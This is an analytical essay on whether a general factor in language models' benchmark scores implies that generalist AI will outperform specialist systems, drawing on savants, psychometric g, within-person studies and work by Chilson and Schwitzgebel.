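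Larger language models do better at most things, and their scores on different benchmarks rise together. But this finding comes from language models, which are all generalists, and including specialist systems could reverse the correlation. Suppose that 80 language models have scores in chess and law that correlate at 0.8. Now add ten chess programs that score four standard deviations above the models' average in chess and two below it in law, and ten legal programs with the opposite profile. The correlation across all 100 systems is −0.36.

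Savants are too rare to weaken the correlations between human abilities, but specialist AI systems can be as common as companies choose to make them. A general factor among language models describes how generalists differ from one another, and doesn't show how well any of them would play against the chess engine Stockfish.

The conclusion wouldn't follow even if all three premises were true. Among 1,000 people, the person with the highest *g* will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above average in *g*. On a task with a *g* loading of 0.7, that person's expected score is 0.7 × 3.2, or about 2.2, standard deviations above average, and about a dozen of the 1,000 will score higher.

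Commenters on *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* reached a similar point by arguing about sport. One said a "sports quotient" obviously exists, because someone who weighs 150 pounds will beat someone who weighs 500 pounds at tennis, sprinting, football and most other sports. Others replied that the heavier person would win at wrestling, and that Olympic athletes have very different builds. Both sides can be right, because general fitness separates athletes from most other people, while the right build for a sport helps separate champions from other athletes. The comparison among athletes is the relevant one when asking which AI system will be the best in the world.

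The argument from savants to specialist AI needs one more premise:

1. Some people have one skill far above their general level.
2. So a high skill does not require broad ability.
3. Being narrow helps the skill to grow.
4. The same is true of machines, and engineers can make them much narrower than any person.
5. So the best system at any particular task will be one that does little else.

Savants are well documented, though their skills fall within a few areas. Machines are even clearer evidence than people that high skill doesn't require broad ability, since a pocket calculator alone is enough to show it.

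The claim that narrowness helps is the weakest part of the analogy. Savants' social difficulties were no worse than those of other autistic adults in the best comparison, and musical savants remember music about as well as trained musicians of ordinary intelligence. If narrowness were a large advantage in itself, musical savants should remember music much better than those musicians do.

In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* (2015), John Tooby, a founder of evolutionary psychology, proposed as a law that any mental program that is clever at one kind of problem must be stupid at other kinds. In his account, evolution built the human mind by bundling many savant-like programs, each good at one kind of problem, such as judging spatial relations or reading emotional expressions. The bundle covers more problems as it grows, but always has gaps. He concluded that there was no master algorithm for general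 intelligence, and that adding more transistors wouldn't make general intelligence appear.

Language models are evidence against that prediction. One family of training methods, applied with growing amounts of data and computing power, has produced systems that write code, summarise contracts and prove theorems. Tooby's law also supports specialist AI less than it seems to, because Tooby recommends joining narrow programs into a collective. A collective that covered many kinds of problem would be a generalist to its users.

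Specialized AI systems still lead general ones in chess but no longer do in mathematics, so the benefit of narrowness depends on the task. Human savants can't help predict which tasks favor specialized AI, because any difference between their aptitude for calendar calculation and for chess doesn't carry over to computers.

### A general factor does not measure breadth

Both inferences confuse the two meanings of "general", breadth of ability and a pattern of correlations across a group. In *Can the* g *Factor Play a Role in Artificial General Intelligence Research?*, Serpico and Frixione (2018) distinguish a "psychometric" *g*, a property of a population, from a "neurocognitive" *g*, which would be a mechanism in each brain. They accept the evidence for the population pattern but doubt that the mechanism exists.

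The arithmetic shows how far breadth and *g* can come apart. Suppose that each score is the sum of a shared ability, which varies across the group with variance *V*, and a part specific to the task, which varies with variance 1. The correlation between any two tasks is then

correlation = *V* / (*V* + 1)

Neither the average level of ability nor the number of tasks appears in the formula.

| Group | Tasks each member can do | Variance of shared ability | Correlation |
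|---|---|---|---|
| Generalists with equal shared ability | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Generalists who differ moderately | 1,000 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Narrow machines that differ greatly | 3 | 9 | 0.9 |

Nobody could calculate correlations between skills in a group of identical generalist AI systems, because their scores would not vary. A group of calculators that can only add, subtract and multiply would show a strong general factor if some handled longer numbers than others, because their scores on all three skills would rise together.

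Ilić (2023) found that one factor accounted for 85% of the variance among 1,232 language models on one leaderboard and 88 models on another. The smaller leaderboard, GLUE, consists of short language exercises, such as judging whether a film review is positive. Doing well on those exercises did not mean a system could plan a journey or write a working program. The factor explained more of the variance than human *g* usually does, but the tasks were much narrower than those in an IQ test.

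The first component of AI models' benchmark scores can weaken even when newer models are better at every task. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) cites Krakauer's finding that this component weakened among recent models, and takes it to mean that scaling produces more specialisation rather than more generality. But suppose that three older models score (50, 50), (60, 60) and (70, 70) on two benchmarks, and three newer ones score (90, 95), (92, 92) and (95, 90). The correlation falls from 1 to −0.97, even though every new model is better at both tasks than every old one. A weaker first component means that a model that beats others on one task is less likely to beat them on another, not that any model can do less.

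*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a 2023 scheme by Morris and colleagues that sorts AI systems into two levels of breadth, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel replaced these in 2025 with five levels based on how many tasks an agent has mastered. Neither scheme requires comparing agents, so neither measures anything like *g*.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet asks whether human *g* is universal or only a broad ability within a human range. He compares it with physical fitness. Results on different fitness tests would all correlate, and a factor analysis would find a "physical *g*", though fitness comes from many interdependent factors. This physical *g* would cover only what human bodies can do. Even the fittest person can't hover or breathe under water, and a fitness test would never reveal this, because everyone would score zero.

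### What holds across people need not hold within one

The argument from *g* to generalist AI also assumes that improving one system's general ability would improve all its skills. Test scores from many people at one time don't show how one person's abilities change. In *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) tested whether scores vary together within one person in the same way as they do between people. They gave 101 adults aged 20 to 31 nine tasks on about 100 days over six months, covering speed in comparing symbols or shapes, memory for lists and positions, and working memory.

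Each person's 100 days of scores allowed correlations to be calculated for that person alone. If *g* worked within people as it does across them, a good day at one task should have been a good day at the rest. Schmiedek and colleagues measured how evenly the nine tasks contributed to the first component, using an index with a maximum of 3. The index was 2.93 across people but averaged 2.08 within one person. The within-person average fell to 1.06 after they removed gradual changes such as gains from practice, and speed then had essentially no connection with the general factor (a loading of −0.06).

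The researchers also tried to predict each person's score on a task on a given day from that person's other scores. For almost all of the tasks, once they had removed the gradual changes, predictions based on correlations from the whole group were no better than guessing the person's own average.

Random error probably explains some of the weakness. One person's scores vary less from day to day than scores vary between people, so chance makes up a larger share of the variation within a person. A day's fluctuation in attention also differs in kind from an enlarged brain or years of schooling. Still, the individuals differed reliably from one another and from the group, which error alone would not produce.

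Psychologists have also found patterns across people that don't hold within each person. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* describes a study by Fisher and colleagues in which people with more fear also avoided more situations. Within individuals, the link was absent in one subgroup and reversed in a few people, who seemed more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid.

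Similarly, if AI models that do well in mathematics also tend to program well, a buyer can use a model's mathematics score to guess how well it will program. But a developer can't use that correlation to predict how more mathematics training will affect a model's programming. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, the same mathematics training had opposite effects on two models' performance at many other tasks.

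### One human design and many AI products

People share a single evolved design. They have the same major brain regions and take a similar number of years to grow up, so the differences in their scores come from fairly small differences in biology and experience. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* puts the correlation between brain size and intelligence in humans at around 0.3, so brain size accounts for about 9% of the variation in intelligence.

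Language models compared in one table may differ a hundredfold in size and come from different years and companies, with different training methods. Size accounted for about 64% of the differences between models on the first component in Hou and colleagues' study, but only about 23% on the general factor in Ilić's, so the share depends heavily on which models and tests researchers choose. Either way, size matters more for models than brain size does for people, partly because it varies much more.

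AI models also build on earlier ones. A developer keeps what worked in the last version, discards failures before release and copies rivals' methods. Comparing a 2023 model with a 2026 model is therefore more like comparing a child with an adult than two adults. *Binet's Error* argues that even in people, the growth of intelligence in childhood and the differences between individuals involve different mechanisms. If so, a strong general factor among models from several years may mostly reflect progress over time, and does not closely correspond to the *g* that psychologists calculate for people of one age.

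A similar percentage of variance, 50% for people and 50% for models, can therefore have quite different causes.

### Limits on brains that don't apply to models

Goldfeder and colleagues base their argument on limited resources, and human limits are unusually rigid. Nobody can double the size of their own brain. *Limits to Learning* lists problems that large brains have already caused for humans, including unusually painful childbirth, babies born at an earlier stage of development than those of other primates, and a long childhood. Time is just as fixed. Someone who is awake for 16 hours a day has about 117,000 waking hours in 20 years, so 10,000 hours of practice at one skill takes up roughly a twelfth of them.

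An AI developer also has a limited budget, but that budget can grow with the number of customers, and the developer can pay for a larger network when tasks interfere with each other. A person learning both Chopin's nocturnes and calendar calculation cannot add a few billion connections to keep the two from interfering.

People and AI systems also become narrow for different reasons. In a savant, the gift and the difficulties may share a cause. For example, a way of perceiving that comes with autism may draw a child to regular patterns, while other features of autism make conversation hard. The gift and the difficulties would then occur together even if neither causes the other. A chess program can only play chess because its developers never tried to teach it anything else. Neither case shows that giving up other abilities improved the skill.

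Copying removes much of the remaining trade-off for AI systems, because a developer can specialise one copy of a model and keep the original, while a person has only one brain. When Bridgewater tuned Qwen for its investors' judgements, the original model kept all its abilities. If tuning had made the new version worse at writing poetry, the firm could still have used the original for poems.

Models can also pass work to specialist tools, but Armstrong and Tooby both saw a serious obstacle here. Tooby wrote that joining narrow programs requires common formats, translation between them and rules for which program takes priority. He had learned about priority halfway up a cliff in the Sierra, when his terror of falling conflicted with the need to keep climbing. In the discussion of Armstrong's post, one commenter noted that mathematicians already know the best way to combine several predictions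 of the same thing. The reply was that the hard part is combining different areas. Another commenter added that someone planning a voyage like Columbus's must decide how much time to spend charming royalty, inspecting ships and testing the crew, and that a specialist in only one of these can't make that decision.

Text and computer code now provide much of the common format that lets a language model use a chess program or a proof checker. No human savant can lend out a gift in this way. The Columbus problem remains, because something still has to judge when to use which tool and how far to trust it. But a general model makes that judgment, so combining a generalist with specialist tools is far more practical than Armstrong's (21, 21, 5) machine suggests.

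### Shared parts and drilled skills

Two more modest claims carry over from people to machines. The first is that skills that use the same components tend to go together. It matters little here whether the components are Thomson's mental elements, a common capacity or the connections of a neural network. If two tasks use the same components, improving them tends to help with both tasks, and learners with better components tend to do better at both. Systems with similar training should therefore have correlated skills, while a language model's skill at law should have little connection to a separate program's skill at chess.

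Great skill at one thing doesn't prove skill at anything else. FC's calendar skill shows this for people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, gave an AI example in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He was trying to explain why models did so well on hard tests but made strange mistakes at work. A model asked to fix a bug might introduce a second one, then bring back the first when told about the second.

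Sutskever imagined two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem, memorises the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does really well. Sutskever and Patel agreed that the second would have the better career. Sutskever thought models were like the first student, "but even more", because companies collect every contest problem ever set and then generate more. Companies may also design training around the tests they want a new model to look good on.

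A student who reaches a high level after 100 hours of practice was probably more able to begin with than one who took 10,000 hours, so comparing them doesn't show that drilling harms anyone. Suppose a contest score is general ability plus the gain from practice, and both students score 100. If 100 hours add 20 points and 10,000 hours add 60, their general abilities are 80 and 40. The same score is weaker evidence of general ability when more of it comes from practice.

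Schmiedek and colleagues' data support this in people. Before the 100 days of practice, participants' working memory scores had correlations of 0.82 to 0.96 with reasoning on a separate paper test, depending on how fast the working memory tasks ran. Afterwards, the correlations were 0.50 to 0.68. The fall was statistically clear at two of the three speeds. Practice can therefore turn a good indicator of reasoning into a mediocre one, but it doesn't always, since the tests of memory for lists and positions kept their connections with other abilities.

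Patel asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours. Sutskever answered that some people have "it", which doesn't explain the difference between the students. Patel then suggested that a model's original training on internet text might amount to 10,000 hours of practice at everything. Sutskever doubted that this training has any human equivalent. He said a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data and knows much less, but knows it more deeply and wouldn't make the mistakes that models make.

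He based his analogy on impressions of 2025 models and gave no measurements. General models have since solved famous open problems that drilling on past answers could not have directly prepared them for, so the "first student" label no longer fits the best of them well. The analogy is still a useful warning about any single benchmark that developers have trained for.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that human patterns of ability are the wrong guide to AI. They define intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve goals in environments, and it is more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. Because there are enormous numbers of both, and no neutral way to weight them, they think no single scale can rank all intelligent things.

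Changing how tasks are weighted can change which of two AI systems ranks higher, even if their scores stay the same. Suppose one system scores 90, 40 and 50 on three tasks, and another scores 50, 80 and 60. With equal weights, the second leads by about 63 to 60. If the first task counts for half and the others for a quarter each, the first system leads by 67.5 to 60.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence "familiar" to the extent that it works like that of the people judging it, and "strange" to the extent that it does not. Dogs are more familiar to people than octopuses are. AI is stranger than either, because it has no body to feed and no evolutionary history in common with animals. They therefore expect AI to combine superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make, sometimes within a single subject.

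The critics' main evidence comes from programs that label images. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people notice no difference, yet the program will give it an absurd label. Critics took these errors as proof that the programs understand nothing. But Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019 that the programs were responding consistently to features of the images that people can't see. People also make consistent errors when they see optical illusions, and nobody takes those errors as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

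Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that a bizarre failure on one task doesn't show that an AI system lacks broad ability, and that a high IQ score doesn't show that it has broad ability. IQ tests predict people's other abilities because human abilities tend to be correlated, and those correlations may not hold in AI systems. For example, Haznitrama and colleagues found that scores on an image version of Raven's puzzles barely correlated with scores on AI benchmarks (0.09), though the result rests on only ten models.

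Their rejection of a single scale is too sweeping for comparisons between similar systems. They concede that a scale loses a lot of information only to the extent that abilities correlate weakly. If scores follow the bell curve, the chance that two randomly chosen models will come in the same order on two benchmarks with correlation *r* is

chance = ½ + arcsin(*r*) / π

If scores are normally distributed, the language model that scores higher on one benchmark has a 50% chance of scoring higher on another when the two benchmarks are unrelated, 67% when their correlation is 0.5, and 84% at Krakauer's average correlation of 0.88. A single score is therefore a fair guide to which language model is better at most things, but a poor guide to how a language model compares with a person, or how either compares with Stockfish.

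Chilson and Schwitzgebel also expect people to keep some advantages for as long as human and machine designs differ. Strangeness alone doesn't guarantee that, because an AI system's abilities can be very uneven by human standards and still all exceed human level. A calculator, for example, is better at some sums than others but better than people at all of them. How long human advantages last depends on how quickly the weakest abilities of AI systems improve, which the concept of strangeness doesn't cover.

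Some autistic people object to the word "savant" because it encourages the belief that autism comes with a special gift, and Joseph Straus has proposed treating such abilities as part of normal human variation. Chilson and Schwitzgebel take savants as a challenge to the belief that high ability in one area tends to go with high ability in another. Savants don't refute that belief, because a tendency allows for exceptions.

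### Can a mind be broad without being clever?

Contributors to LessWrong have debated whether generality, meaning breadth, might be independent of intelligence, meaning how well a system does what it does. One argument for independence is that a Go program is very good but very narrow, while an insect is not very clever but finds food, avoids danger and reproduces in a varied and changing world. Natural selection would quickly eliminate an animal that could do only one of those things, so most animals may be quite general.

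The other side doubts that breadth means much without competence. A chicken can peck at a Rubik's Cube, but random turns would have a better chance of solving it. Male jewel beetles try to mate with beer bottles, which suggests that their apparent generality depends on a simple picture of the world that happens to work in most places where they live. One proposed compromise is that people ordinarily use "intelligence" to mean breadth multiplied by competence. A very skilled but very narrow program would then score low, and so would a machine that could attempt anything but succeed at almost nothing.

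The answer depends on how "general" is defined. Hernández-Orallo shows that if a general agent is one with similar success across many tasks, an agent that fails at everything is as general as one that succeeds at everything. Measuring how much an agent's scores vary can also mislead, because scores of 6, 6, 4 and 6 vary more than scores of 3, 3, 2 and 3, although the first agent did twice as well on every task. The 2021 method based on task difficulty was an attempt to measure generality separately from overall performance.

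None of these definitions covers the ability to learn something new, which is what the LessWrong entry *general intelligence* means by the term. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, whereas a person can look at both and imagine a dam with a honeycomb structure inside. A commenter on Armstrong's post similarly suspected that the closest thing the mind has to a general module is one that acquires skills and creates specialised modules for them. On this view, a generalist is whatever can most easily learn to specialise, and the range of things it can already do is only a symptom of that ability.

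Two qualities can be independent in principle and still compete for the same resources. *Orthogonality is expensive* argues that full generality takes too many resources, so real systems lie along a curve on which more generality means less specialised skill. The steepness of the curve would determine whether we end up with one fully general system, several fairly general ones or many specialists. The paper attributes the trade-off to no free lunch theorems, but those theorems treat narrow and broad learners alike, so the paper is mistaken if it means that they favour narrow systems. Longpre and colleagues' experiments with languages showed that the steepness can be measured, but nobody seems to have measured it for tasks as different as chess and law.
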